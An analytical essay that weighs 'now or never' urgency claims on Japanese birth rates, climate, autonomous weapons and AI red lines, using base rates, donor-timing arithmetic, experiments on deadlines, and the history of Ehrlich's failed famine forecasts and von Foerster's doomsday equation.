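# Skepticism toward "now or never" claims: the record of past deadlines and how to judge urgency about AI risk

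## What is a now-or-never claim?

A now-or-never claim is a claim that action must come before some point because later action will fail or do much less good. Politicians, campaigners and scientists make such claims about very different problems. In January 2023 Fumio Kishida, then prime minister of Japan, told parliament that it was "now or never" for policy on births and child-rearing (The Jakarta Post, 2023). On 10 April 2024 Simon Stiell, head of the United Nations climate secretariat, said in a speech that humanity had two years left "to save the world" (Borenstein and Keaten, 2024). In September 2025 a group of former heads of state, Nobel laureates and AI researchers signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, urging governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026, "before the window for meaningful intervention closes".

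Friends of the Earth made another now-or-never claim in the second half of 2026, when its *Tell the government* petition asked British ministers to act for nature "before it's too late". *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) makes the same kind of appeal about AI, and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) has its deadline in the headline. A Stockholm climate charity calls itself the We Don't Have Time Foundation, and since August 2026 it has campaigned against the phrase "we have more time".

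Skeptics conclude from this that if advocates of most causes usually say time is short, hearing it about one cause tells a listener little about whether that cause is more urgent than the others. Some skeptics also say that advocates talk this way out of habit or because it benefits them. The geographer Mike Hulme calls the habit of campaigning with "X years left" dates "deadline-ism".

The critique concerns how much a now-or-never claim tells the listener. The claim may still be true, just as a house with a faulty alarm can still burn down. The critique also applies mainly to the bare statement that time is short. An advocate who explains why time is short and gives a deadline has given the listener something to check.

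### The parts of a claim

A complete now-or-never claim has four parts: a date or period, a mechanism that closes the window, a reason why late action is much worse than early action, and a requested action. (The closing window is the period in which an action still works, together with whatever ends it.)

Kishida's government supplied all four. According to *Major policies of the Kishida Cabinet*, from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, the country had six or seven years, until the start of the 2030s, before the number of young people would begin to fall at twice the current pace and the decline in the birthrate would become "unstoppable". The government therefore wanted, among other things, to double the budget of its agency for children and families. In remarks on 17 March 2023, Kishida said there had been 799,700 births in 2022, almost 200,000 fewer than five years earlier.

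The mechanism behind this deadline is very solid. The Diplomat's *Japan's Population Crisis Nears Point of No Return* (2023) ties the deadline to the falling number of women of childbearing age, and demographers can count most of the women who will be of that age in the mid-2030s because they were already alive when Kishida spoke.

"Unstoppable" was an overstatement. Total births equal the number of women multiplied by the births per woman, so if the number of women falls by a fifth, births per woman must rise by a quarter to keep total births the same (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). That is harder and probably more expensive, but not impossible, and nothing in the arithmetic makes 2030 the year it becomes impossible. The claim was right about the mechanism but understated what late action could do. Someone who judged the whole claim as simply true or false would get one of those parts wrong.

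Other claims are missing a part. During the UN climate summit in Antalya in November 2026, activists from the campaign group 350.org hung a banner from the city's clock tower that read "NO TIME. ACT NOW." Eceçelik (2026), in *Time is running out at COP31*, explains that they wanted a fair, fast and fully funded move away from fossil fuels, and points out that heat, floods and drought do damage while the diplomats talk. That damage is a reason to act quickly, but it doesn't identify a point after which the same decision would stop working, so the banner has no date that could turn out to be wrong.

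Stiell's speech did contain a mechanism, though perhaps not the one a listener would guess from the title. The two years came from a diplomatic calendar, not from a physical process due to finish in 2026. In the transcript published by Chatham House, the London institute that hosted him, he concedes that some people may find the title melodramatic and then explains the deadline. Under the Paris Agreement, governments submit national climate plans in rounds. The existing plans, taken together, would barely cut emissions by 2030. A new round was due early the next year, and poorer countries could carry out strong plans only if richer ones first agreed on more finance.

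### Event, target and opportunity deadlines

What would count against a deadline depends on what sort of deadline it is.

An event deadline is a date by which someone predicts a disaster will happen. The prediction fails if the date passes without the disaster, unless people heeded the warning and prevented the harm, which makes it a self-defeating forecast. Event forecasts can also be wrong because the harm arrives sooner than predicted. Japan's births fell below 800,000 in 2022, which Dawn notes was eight years earlier than the government had expected.

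A target deadline is the last moment at which people can act and still meet a target they have chosen. The United Nations, for example, wants to end AIDS by 2030. *Access is key to ending AIDS, UN warns, in call to action* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that UN leaders think the science and the tools exist but that funding cuts, inequality and discriminatory laws threaten the goal. The deadline for action must fall somewhat before 2030, at the last point when faster prevention and treatment could still meet the goal. To refute such a deadline, one would have to show that the calculation behind it was mistaken or that a late start still met the target. An uneventful 2031 would not show whether the deadline was right. Later work would still be worthwhile if the target were missed, because 41 million people are living with HIV and treating them will be worth as much after 2030 as before. Stiell's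 deadline is also a target deadline. He wanted plans in line with 1.5°C of warming when, by his figure, the world was heading for 2.7°C.

An opportunity deadline is a date after which, its proponents say, a law, treaty or other remedy will no longer be possible. The claim is false if governments adopt the remedy after that date and it works about as well as it would have before. This kind of claim is the hardest to score because a politician's target date looks just like a date on which an opportunity really disappears.

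The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, show how hard it is to tell whether a deadline is real. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set a deadline for a binding agreement, and the negotiators missed it. The talks ended in November 2026 with a promise of further talks and no firm commitment, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). According to *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026), the negotiators agreed only to work on a possible accord by 2028, while more than 100 countries that wanted binding rules pointed to AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Negotiations are continuing, but the missed deadline may still have been the last good chance to act if, by 2028, armies have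 come to depend on the weapons and refuse to give them up. We could only know that from what happens to a later treaty.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is similarly ambiguous. It warns of a gradual change, in which human control over AI becomes "increasingly difficult" in the coming years, but asks for an agreement by the end of 2026. It doesn't say that a later agreement would be too late.

A false alarm is a warning of a danger that was not real. A warning of a real danger that people averted does not count as one. A missed warning is a sound warning that people ignored until the harm came. The base rate is how often claims of a given kind have turned out true. If 3 of 20 dated warnings about a subject came true, the base rate is 15%, which is a starting estimate for the next warning before anyone examines its particular evidence. The reference class is the set of past cases to which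 one compares the new claim, and choosing it takes judgment. One could compare Kishida's warning with other predictions of demographic ruin or with official projections of the size of a generation already born, and there is little reason to expect the same base rate in both.

### Importance and urgency

A problem's importance is how bad it is, and its urgency is how much is lost by waiting to address it. People often confuse the two, partly because "urgent" can mean "very bad" in ordinary speech.

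An example from the EA Forum shows the difference between importance and urgency. The forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In *Should we consider "urgency" as a factor of cause prioritization?*, the user jackchang110 (2023) proposed adding urgency to the usual criteria for choosing causes. Another user, Charlie Guthmann, imagined a student with a quiz on Monday worth 10% of the grade and a test on Friday worth 20%, on different material. The test is twice as important, but the student has most of the week to prepare for it, and one more day of study would hardly raise the score, so the time before Monday should go to the quiz. If the teacher moves the quiz to Wednesday, it becomes less urgent but is still worth 10%.

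Another participant in the thread objected to the word itself, since animals on farms are suffering at every moment and it seems odd to call that less than urgent. The objection has some force. If a reform would spare a million animals a year, delaying it by a year means a million more animals suffer. Yet the reform may be just as achievable next year, and in that case the delay, though bad, doesn't remove the chance to act. Octopus farming is different if a commenter in *Urgency in the ITN framework*, another forum discussion, is right that the industry is still so young that stopping it now could be far easier than challenging an established business in five or ten years.

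The difference matters to anyone who has money or working hours to divide. *Time limited opportunities and priority*, also a forum post, describes a toy case with two projects that cost $1 million each. Project A does 10 units of good and will always be available, while project B does 6 units and is available only this year. A donor who has $1 million in total should pick A, regardless of B's time limit. A donor who receives $1 million every year should do B now and A next year, for a total of 16 units. Doing A first would yield only 10, because B would no longer be available next year. B is less important but should go first, purely because it expires. Most foundations, governments and working people are closer to the second donor.

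The standard scoring method in effective altruism has no place for this. As the EA Forum tells its history, Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt put it into quantitative form in late 2014 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. It multiplies three factors:

- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
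- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

The percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. None of the factors includes time. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* also ranks causes at a single point in time, by what one more dollar achieves at the current level of spending.

One reply to jackchang110 pointed out that simply adding urgency as a fourth factor would not work, because the units would no longer cancel to give good per dollar. Guthmann proposed letting the existing factors vary with the date. Others would count urgency under neglectedness, by including the money that later donors will bring, or under tractability, as in the octopus case. Another participant quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who gives reasons of this sort for tackling earlier risks first: later generations can't deal with those risks, later risks will probably attract more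 resources, and work on distant risks is more likely to be misdirected.

### Spending now or later

For a single donor the question comes down to a comparison. Convergence Analysis' *Crucial questions about optimal timing of work and donations* frames it as a choice between giving now and investing in order to give later. Let v(now) be the good that one unit of a resource does today, v(later) the good that one unit will do at the later date in its best available use, and r the growth of the resource while it waits. Spending now is better when

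v(now) > v(later) × (1 + r)

Suppose that $1,000 pays for 100 vaccinations today and that invested money grows by 5% in a year. If $1,000 will pay for 97 vaccinations next year, a donor who waits can buy 97 × 1.05, or about 102, so waiting is slightly better. If it will pay for only 90, waiting yields 94.5 and the donor should give now. The two options break even at about 95. Over ten years at the same rate, the money grows by 63% and the break-even point drops to about 61. The rule also applies to effort, although r is then harder to estimate. For example, a student who trains for three years before starting work on a problem may be several times as useful afterward.

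A literal now-or-never claim means that v(later) is at or near zero, but in the one-year example a drop of 5% is enough to justify giving now. Similarly, if nothing else changes, giving now is better once the chance that the window will close within the year and make the money useless exceeds about 4.8%. A donor can therefore think a deadline is very probably wrong and still have good reason to give before it.

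## Why do so many causes say that time is running out?

If advocates set deadlines out of self-interest, as some skeptics say, then the deadlines should benefit the advocates. Experiments give good evidence that deadlines get people to do things that benefit themselves, but there is much less evidence that deadlines raise money for good causes.

### Do deadlines make people act?

Some people will choose a task with a short deadline over one with a larger reward. Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) named this tendency in *The Mere Urgency Effect*. The Press Herald describes one of their experiments, in which people could write one product review for three Hershey's Kisses or a different one for five. Almost everyone chose the five. The researchers then told another group that they had 10 minutes to complete one task and 24 hours for the other, and a supposedly random computer program always attached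 the smaller reward to the more urgent task. This time 31% chose the three chocolates. When the reward was money instead, many people again chose the urgent task that paid less.

Ercolano (2018) reports in *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines* that the effect was stronger in people who felt busy. It was weaker when the researchers reminded people of the payoffs at the moment of choice. Over two-thirds of the group with deadlines still took the better reward, and the others gave up only two chocolates, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would move their savings or change their votes because of a deadline. But it suggests that a deadline draws attention away from what an action achieves, and that asking about the payoff helps.

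Ercolano describes a second paper by Zhu, with different co-authors, on distant deadlines. People who had a long time to plan a party or their retirement thought the task was harder than people with less time did, though the effect was smaller for tasks with clear steps. The researchers argue that seeing a task as harder can lead people to put it off or give up on it. If the same is true of public problems, an advocate who honestly says "we have forty years" risks making the problem look hopeless, which is a reason to prefer a nearer date.

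The evidence from charities is less favorable to deadlines. For *Now or never! The effect of deadlines on charitable giving*, Damgaard and Gravert (2014) sent about 62,000 emails and text messages to a large Danish charity's past donors. Each message promised that an anonymous donor would add a dollar or two for every person who gave before a deadline. Email recipients had 3, 10 or 34 days to give. Text message recipients had until midnight the next day, 3 days or 34 days.

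The length of the deadline had no statistically significant effect on how many people gave. Whatever the deadline, most who gave did so in the first two or three days, which the researchers call the "now-or-never" effect. The published version, Damgaard and Gravert (2017), covers about 53,000 donors and also reports no effect on the number who gave.

The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from short deadlines, since slightly more people gave by text under them and the 34-day text group had only 115 donors. The harm was clearer, as about 3% of the people who received short deadlines by text asked to leave the mailing list, compared with 1.5% of those who had 34 days. A reminder sent three days before the 10-day email deadline brought in more donors (46 instead of 30, from groups of about 8,700) but also made people 75% more likely to unsubscribe.

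Aarhus University titled its summary of the research *Longer deadlines make people donate more money*, which is a stronger claim than the data can support. The nine email donors who had 34 days gave an average of 417 kroner, compared with 169 kroner for those who had three days. With only nine people in the longer-deadline group, one or two generous donors could account for much of the difference.

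Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021), in *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, also tried having no deadline at all. They wrote to 3,276 people in New Zealand and offered to give $10 to charity for each person who completed a five-minute survey. They also recount an older experiment by Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, who offered students $5 each to fill in a long questionnaire. The share of people who did what the researchers asked was:

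| Task | Short deadline | Long deadline | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donate by text message (Denmark) | 3.9% (next day) | 3.5% (34 days) | not tested |
| Complete a survey to earn money for charity (New Zealand) | 6.6% (one week) | 5.5% (one month) | 8.3% |
| Complete a questionnaire for $5 (students) | 60% (five days) | 42% (three weeks) | 25% |

In New Zealand, the one-week and one-month groups differed by only 11 responses, but the group with no deadline produced 30 more than the one-month group. By contrast, students working for their own $5 responded least when they had no deadline. Knowles and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. The New Zealand letter may have served as a reminder while it lay on the kitchen table, or people may interpret a missing deadline differently when the money goes to someone else.

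Most of these deadlines applied to a bonus or a survey, not the problem itself, so nobody in these experiments heard that a disaster was near. The closest test of a now-or-never claim is another study that Knowles and colleagues review. The economist Dean Karlan and others added the words "now is the time to give" to some appeal letters, and donations did not rise.

Fundraisers still believe in urgency. Blue State, a fundraising agency, says that need and urgency are central to the success of any appeal. Philanthropy Daily also advises charities to build urgency, but distinguishes arbitrary deadlines from real ones, such as a shelter's need for coats before winter. The Danish results suggest one reason the belief lasts. A charity that sets a three-day deadline will receive nearly all its gifts within three days and may credit the deadline, even though the gifts would have arrived just as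 quickly if donors had been given a month.

### Competition for attention

Advocates also have to get noticed, and the pressure to exaggerate for attention is easier to document. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (Mathur et al., 2023) analyzed more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and political organizations during the 2020 US election cycle. It measured six tactics for getting people to open an email. Three deceive the recipient outright, for example by making the message look like part of an ongoing conversation, and the other three use curiosity and pressure. The median active sender used the deceptive tactics 5% of the time and the others 37% of the time.

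False urgency is one of the pressure tactics. The Cyber Post lists countdown timers, fake deadlines and fake goals as examples. The 37% figure also covers sensational subject lines and vague ones that withhold information, so the rate for false urgency alone is presumably lower.

The senders refined these tactics through A/B testing, sending different versions of an email to different people and keeping the one that did better. If urgent subject lines get more people to open an email, campaigns that test this way will send more of them, even if nobody has judged that time is short. But election campaigns are unusual because they have a real deadline, after which a donation is useless. Mathur and colleagues show that one large group of professional persuaders routinely uses manipulation, but this is weak evidence about climate scientists or AI researchers.

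Journalists also add pressure. Donella Meadows, the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, complained that the media discover a problem, goad extremists into dramatic statements about it, then turn to the doubters and finally drop the topic. She had seen this happen twice with the environment. Her complaint was based on personal observation rather than measurement, but there is also evidence that environmental forecasts are less visible when they include uncertainty.

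The economist Anthony Downs described a cycle of public attention in his 1972 article "Up and Down with Ecology". At first a problem worries some experts but few other people. Then dramatic events alarm the public, which becomes enthusiastic about solving it. Interest declines as people realize what a solution would cost, and the issue then gets less attention for a long time. Downs thought conditions were usually worse before the public noticed a problem than when public concern peaked. If so, the level of public alarm is a poor guide to how serious a problem is.

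Downs's cycle also gives advocates a sound reason to hurry. A law that could pass in the year of alarm may fail three years later, even if the problem hasn't changed. An advocate can be right about this opportunity deadline and still wrongly present it as the date of a disaster.

The opportunity may not vanish entirely, however. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea on 2,071 cases in which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the areas where activity before and after the peak could be compared, it averaged 66% higher afterward. Reorganizing agencies is only a rough sign of political attention, and the federal government was growing for other reasons too. Still, an advocate who misses the peak will probably find more government activity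 on the issue than there was before the public noticed it.

### The life cycle of an apocalypse

In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor argues more broadly that there is far more demand for predictions of technological doom than actual doom. He begins after the First World War, when many writers and politicians expected new weapons to destroy civilization. He then covers nuclear fallout, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and finally AI.

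He thinks these fears spread in much the same way. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound, given their assumptions. Some of them then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, with looser arguments but with caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists retell the story without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

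One of his examples of a caveat comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. Some readers took the title as a prediction, so its authors added a note saying that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032.

His account of how caveats disappear is plausible, and it fits what Meadows saw. The lifespan of twenty or thirty years fits his own cases less well. By his dates, the fear of a permanently radioactive Earth lasted a decade or two, while global warming held public attention from the late 1980s until at least 2021, which is more than thirty years. The interwar fear of new weapons didn't end in boredom, because the war came.

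In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly from the air. Landau-Taylor counts this as a failed prophecy, and civilization did survive. But he also estimates that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, and bombers devastated London, Dresden and Tokyo. A listener in 1932 who allowed for Baldwin's exaggeration would still have had good reason to be afraid.

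Pollution is another awkward case. Landau-Taylor himself says that in the 1970s most wealthy countries required industry to filter and treat its waste, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Public fear of smog would then have faded even if every warning about it had been accurate. We therefore can't tell from fading interest whether a warning was a false alarm or described a danger that people then averted.

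He doesn't compare how true and false predictions spread, so he hasn't shown that this pattern is a mark of false ones. Most sound warnings probably also start with specialists and lose detail on their way to the public.

Landau-Taylor points out that popular fear of technological doom hardly existed before 1914. Even the worry that coal would run out stayed among intellectuals. He believes the fear is a cultural habit that began with the First World War. That could be right, but the fear may instead have grown along with the danger, since people before 1914 had no weapon that could destroy a city in a day. Landau-Taylor accepts that technology has become more destructive, and he says each prediction should be judged on its technical merits. His history is a good reason to look for missing steps in an argument, but it doesn't show that any particular argument has them.

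### Sincere reasons for saying that time is short

Even if nobody gained anything from deadlines, most advocates would probably still say that time is short, because people who think a problem is urgent are the most likely to take it up. Suppose 1,000 people study a problem, and their honest estimates of the time left average 30 years. Fifty of them think it is less than ten years and quit their jobs to campaign. The public then hears fifty sincere and knowledgeable people agree that less than ten years are left, and hears very little from the other 950.

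The campaigners could still be right, and they may even have studied the problem most carefully. But their agreement is weak evidence, because anyone who disagreed would have been less likely to join them. A survey of all 1,000 would be much more informative. Skeptics select themselves in the same way, since those who write articles against a warning are mostly the people who found it least convincing.

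Donors also sort themselves by when they think money will do the most good. Someone who believes it will do more good in twenty years invests it quietly and has no reason to campaign. Other people act on an early date without thinking it is the most likely one, as do some people who plan for early AI timelines.

Several causes can also be urgent at once, even though they can't all be the best use of the same dollar. The number of Japanese women of childbearing age has nothing to do with how quickly octopus farming is growing, so having little time to act on one problem is no evidence against having little time to act on the other.

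Suppose that advocates of 20 unrelated causes each say that their window to act will close within five years, and that each claim has a 10% chance of being true. A skeptic who dismissed all 20 claims would be right about 18 of them on average, but would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of dismissing at least one that was true.

Real deadlines can also recur. Each round of climate plans under the Paris Agreement, for example, has a date after which it is too late to strengthen those plans. A campaigner who called for action "now" before every round would seem to be raising false alarms, but could be right each time about that round's plans.

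Finally, each generation sees its own dangers most clearly. People in 1932 could study bombers but not today's AI. They also knew how earlier dangers had turned out, and a danger that people have survived tends to look smaller than it did at the time. We look back at their fears in the same way, so we may well overrate our own by comparison. But some of what looks like bias toward the present is reasonable, because people usually know more about a danger when it is close, and they can act only on the dangers of their own time.

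### What a motive tells the listener

An advocate's motive affects how much weight their claims deserve. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a window is closing. If an advocate would say "time is running out" 95% of the time when the window is closing and 90% of the time when it isn't, hearing it should raise the listener's estimate only to 10.5%. If another speaker would say it just as often when the window is closing, but only 10% of the time when it isn't, hearing it should raise the estimate to 51%.

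The habitual advocate's statement is nearly worthless as evidence, so it leaves the estimate at about 10%. Skeptics who go from "they would say that anyway" to "so it's false" are making a mistake, because lowering the estimate well below 10% would take evidence about the window itself.

Kishida's government, for instance, had a motive to make the birth figures sound alarming because it had a budget increase to justify. The motive did not change the figures, but it is a good reason to check the parts of the claim that the government could choose, such as the word "unstoppable".

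People who oppose action have motives too. A company facing an expensive new rule benefits from saying that there is plenty of time, and a magazine that tells readers not to worry about the latest predicted catastrophe is also competing for attention. We should check the company's figures and the magazine's history just as we would check an advocate's deadline.

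## What happened to the deadlines on population?

Two American books of the late 1960s set the best-known deadlines on population. They gave dates for mass famine, and the dates passed without it.

### The famines of the 1970s

William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. They argued that populations in poor countries were growing rapidly while farm output stagnated, so several of these countries would reach a food crisis by 1975 and be unable to pay for enough imports. The United States was the only large wheat exporter with a history of giving wheat away, and the brothers calculated that it could not feed everyone even if it farmed all its land.

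The Paddocks proposed triage, the method army doctors use to sort the wounded. The United States would send food only to countries that its help could save. It would send none to countries that could get by without help or to countries that were past saving, and the Paddocks put India and Egypt in the last group. They accepted that conditions there would get worse at once.

Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* appeared a year later, in 1968. Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, wrote it with his wife Anne, though the publisher credited only him. Smithsonian Magazine describes it as a quickly written, cheaply bound paperback that few people noticed at first. It eventually sold about 3 million copies.

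On the opening page Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He was less certain later in the book, where he wrote that the misery of 1968 would continue for perhaps two decades if the optimists were right, and that massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's" if the pessimists were. He thought most of the evidence favored the pessimists and that governments should plan as if they were right. Ehrlich himself left these caveats off the first page, whereas Landau-Taylor blames activists and journalists for stripping the caveats from predictions of doom.

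Ehrlich made two claims. His famine forecast was an event deadline, and he said it was already too late to prevent the famine. His now-or-never claim was that mankind would "breed itself into oblivion" unless it brought births into balance with deaths. He gave no firm date for oblivion, but he said the next nine years would "probably tell the story".

Critics often quote another prediction against Ehrlich, that India couldn't possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. Ehrlich was quoting, with approval, an expert named Raymond Ewell. Ewell thought India might manage it by 1990 and could do it by 2000. Ehrlich himself added that nobody he had met who knew the situation expected India to be self-sufficient in food by 1971, "if ever".

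Ehrlich wanted the United States to control its population through incentives and penalties, and "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". His proposals included higher taxes on larger families, a powerful federal department of population, better contraceptives and legal abortion. He praised the Paddocks' triage and would have ended food aid to India. He also supported compulsory sterilization for Indian men with three or more children. According to the journalist Jerusalem Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, he wanted the United States to help by sending helicopters and surgical instruments.

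In the last chapter, "What If I'm Wrong?", Ehrlich argued that his measures would do good even if the famines never came. That was reasonable for contraceptives and farm research, but a bad argument for cutting off food aid to India, which by his own figures had received a quarter of the American wheat crop in 1966. If Washington had stopped the aid during another drought, it might have caused the famine Ehrlich expected.

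### Why the famines didn't come

The forecasts in Ehrlich's book did not all fail equally.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s (Ehrlich) | Famines killed a few million people |
| The world death rate rises substantially (Ehrlich) | It fell from 13 per 1,000 in 1965–74 to 10 per 1,000 in 1985–90 |
| India cannot feed 200 million more people by 1980 (Ewell) | India added nearly that many, and its harvests kept pace |
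| India's grain harvest of 93 to 95 million tons is at its maximum (Louis Bean, also quoted by Ehrlich) | The 1970–71 harvest was about 108 million tons |
| At current rates, world population doubles in about 37 years (Ehrlich) | It doubled in about 44 years |

Ehrlich was nearly right about the number of people, the most alarming-sounding part of his argument, but wrong about food. The world's population has more than doubled since he wrote, yet the average person now has more to eat. By one count, the share of people undernourished fell from 33% to about 16% by 2010.

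Higher crop yields explain most of this. Traditional wheat grows tall, and if a farmer gives it a lot of fertilizer, the heavy heads pull the stalks over. Plant breeders produced short, stiff varieties of wheat and rice that could carry more grain. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tons in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Worldwide, an acre of cereals now yields roughly three times as much as it did in the early 1960s.

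Ehrlich called the new seeds a hopeful sign but said nobody could yet evaluate their potential. That was fair at the time, but the same uncertainty was a good reason not to write that the battle to feed humanity was over. When the Indian diplomat Madan Kaul said he hoped his country would be self-sufficient by 1971, Ehrlich called this a fantasy. Kaul was much closer to the truth, and Ehrlich dropped his prediction about 1971 from the 1971 edition.

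Births per woman also fell, from about five worldwide in the 1960s to fewer than two and a half today. Parents chose smaller families as more children survived, more girls went to school, and more couples could get contraceptives. Ehrlich's first chapter had described a similar change in rich countries. World population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year in 1968, the year his book came out, and is now below 1%.

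People in 1968 had good reason to worry about food. Drought had ruined Indian harvests in 1965 and 1966, and world food production per person had fallen by 2% in a single year. China's famine of 1959–61 had killed tens of millions, largely because of government policy. The famines of the 1970s, such as in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, also had more to do with war, poverty and bad government than with a world shortage of food. Someone who took Ehrlich's warning as a reason to pay for crop research would have spent the money well.

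### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, made the opposite mistake. In 1960 he and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an equation for world population in the journal *Science*:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. For 1960, the bracket is 66.87, or about 64.1 when raised to the power 0.99. Dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion people. As t approaches 2026.87, the bracket shrinks toward zero and N grows without limit. The value 2026.87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, which the paper called doomsday.

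Von Foerster and his colleagues warned that our descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) explains that von Foerster correctly assumed human ingenuity would keep most people fed.

The equation fitted the past remarkably well. Ehrlich's book has rough figures for world population of 500 million in 1650, 1 billion in 1850 and 2 billion in 1930. The equation gives 504 million, 1.07 billion and 1.93 billion. It even did well for decades after its publication:

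| Year | Equation (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

In 1990, thirty years after the paper came out, the world population was larger than the equation predicted. Anyone who checked only the totals would have expected doomsday to come slightly early. By 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people.

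The growth rate would have been a better test of von Foerster's equation than the total population. In ordinary exponential growth, the doubling time stays the same. In the equation, each doubling takes about half the time left until late 2026, so the doublings come faster and faster. The growth rate it implies is 0.99 ÷ (2026.87 − t), or about 1.5% in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. In 1968, the population of El Salvador, the fastest-growing country in Ehrlich's list, was doubling every 19 years, which is about 3.7% a year. To match the equation, the whole world would have had to grow faster than that from 2000 onward. Real growth had been slowing since the late 1960s, so the equation was already failing while its totals still looked good.

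Von Foerster and his colleagues justified their accelerating curve by arguing that people cooperate and share what they learn, so a larger population should be better at overcoming natural limits. This fits much of human history fairly well, when better farming and medicine mainly meant that more children survived. The argument stopped holding once parents who could feed more children chose to have fewer. The data available in 1960 contained no worldwide fall in births per woman, so a curve fitted to those data could not show when one would begin.

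The equation gave an infinite population in 2026, which is impossible, so we could have known in 1960 that it would fail before then. But we couldn't have known from that alone whether growth would end in a gentle decline in births or in a catastrophe. Researchers have since fitted similar curves to economic growth.

### A bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought that shortages would lead people to find new supplies and substitutes. Ehrlich had written that he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in the year 2000. Simon replied in *Social Science Quarterly* by offering a different bet. Ehrlich could choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away, and Simon would bet that their inflation-adjusted prices would fall by then.

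Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and in September 1980 they bought, on paper, $1,000 worth of the metals, $200 of each. If the same quantities cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it. The world's population grew by about 800 million in those ten years, but the inflation-adjusted price of the metals fell to about $424. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

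Simon also had lucky timing. Metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of inflation and oil shocks, and they had fallen by 1990. Economists who later reran the bet over other ten-year periods found that Simon would have lost many of them. Metal prices over a single decade depend heavily on recessions, wars and new mines, so the result was weak evidence about whether resources would eventually run out. It did count against Ehrlich's confidence, since he had picked the metals himself. The bet did not cover food, where the case against his forecast was much stronger.

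### What governments did in the name of urgency

India came closest to carrying out the compulsory measures Ehrlich wanted. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency in June 1975, jailed her opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay then pushed a mass sterilization drive in which officials had quotas to fill. The government sterilized more than 8 million people in 1976–77, according to Demsas, and sometimes made ration cards conditional on the operation. Voters removed Gandhi in March 1977, partly out of anger at the drive.

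Demsas writes that the starvation Ehrlich predicted never came, "but the policies he advocated for did". This is true, but it doesn't show that Ehrlich caused those policies. India had run a national family planning program since 1952, sixteen years before *The Population Bomb*, and was already paying people to be sterilized in the 1960s. President Lyndon Johnson was using American food aid to press India for farm reform and birth control before the book came out.

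Foreign alarm probably still made the abuses easier. Western governments and lenders had told Indian officials for years that time was short, and Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, praised India's determination on population in 1976. Ehrlich was the most famous person raising the alarm, and he had explicitly defended compulsion. But the biggest change in 1975 was that Indians lost the courts, newspapers and elections that could have stopped the government. The *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) says that his overemphasis on population growth "influenced oppressive policies" in parts of the world, which is a modest and believable claim.

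The link to China's one-child policy is less direct. Song Jian, a missile scientist, learned about mathematical models of population from European researchers in the late 1970s. He and his colleagues calculated that if Chinese women kept having three children each, the country would have more than 4 billion people by 2080. Leaders introduced the one-child policy in 1979 and 1980, and officials enforced it with fines, forced abortions and sterilizations.

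The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh thinks Song's projections played a large part in that decision. Other scholars think the leaders had already largely made up their minds and used the projections to justify the policy. The calculation held births per woman constant for a century, though they were already falling fast. Much of the reduction that Song thought China urgently needed had happened before the one-child policy began, as the average fell from almost six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by 1978.

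### Ehrlich's defense

Ehrlich never accepted that the book had failed. *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009) maintained that the book's basic message was even more important than it had been forty years earlier, and called the book "much too optimistic". In a later interview with the Stanford Woods Institute, Ehrlich conceded only that he would give some things "different emphasis".

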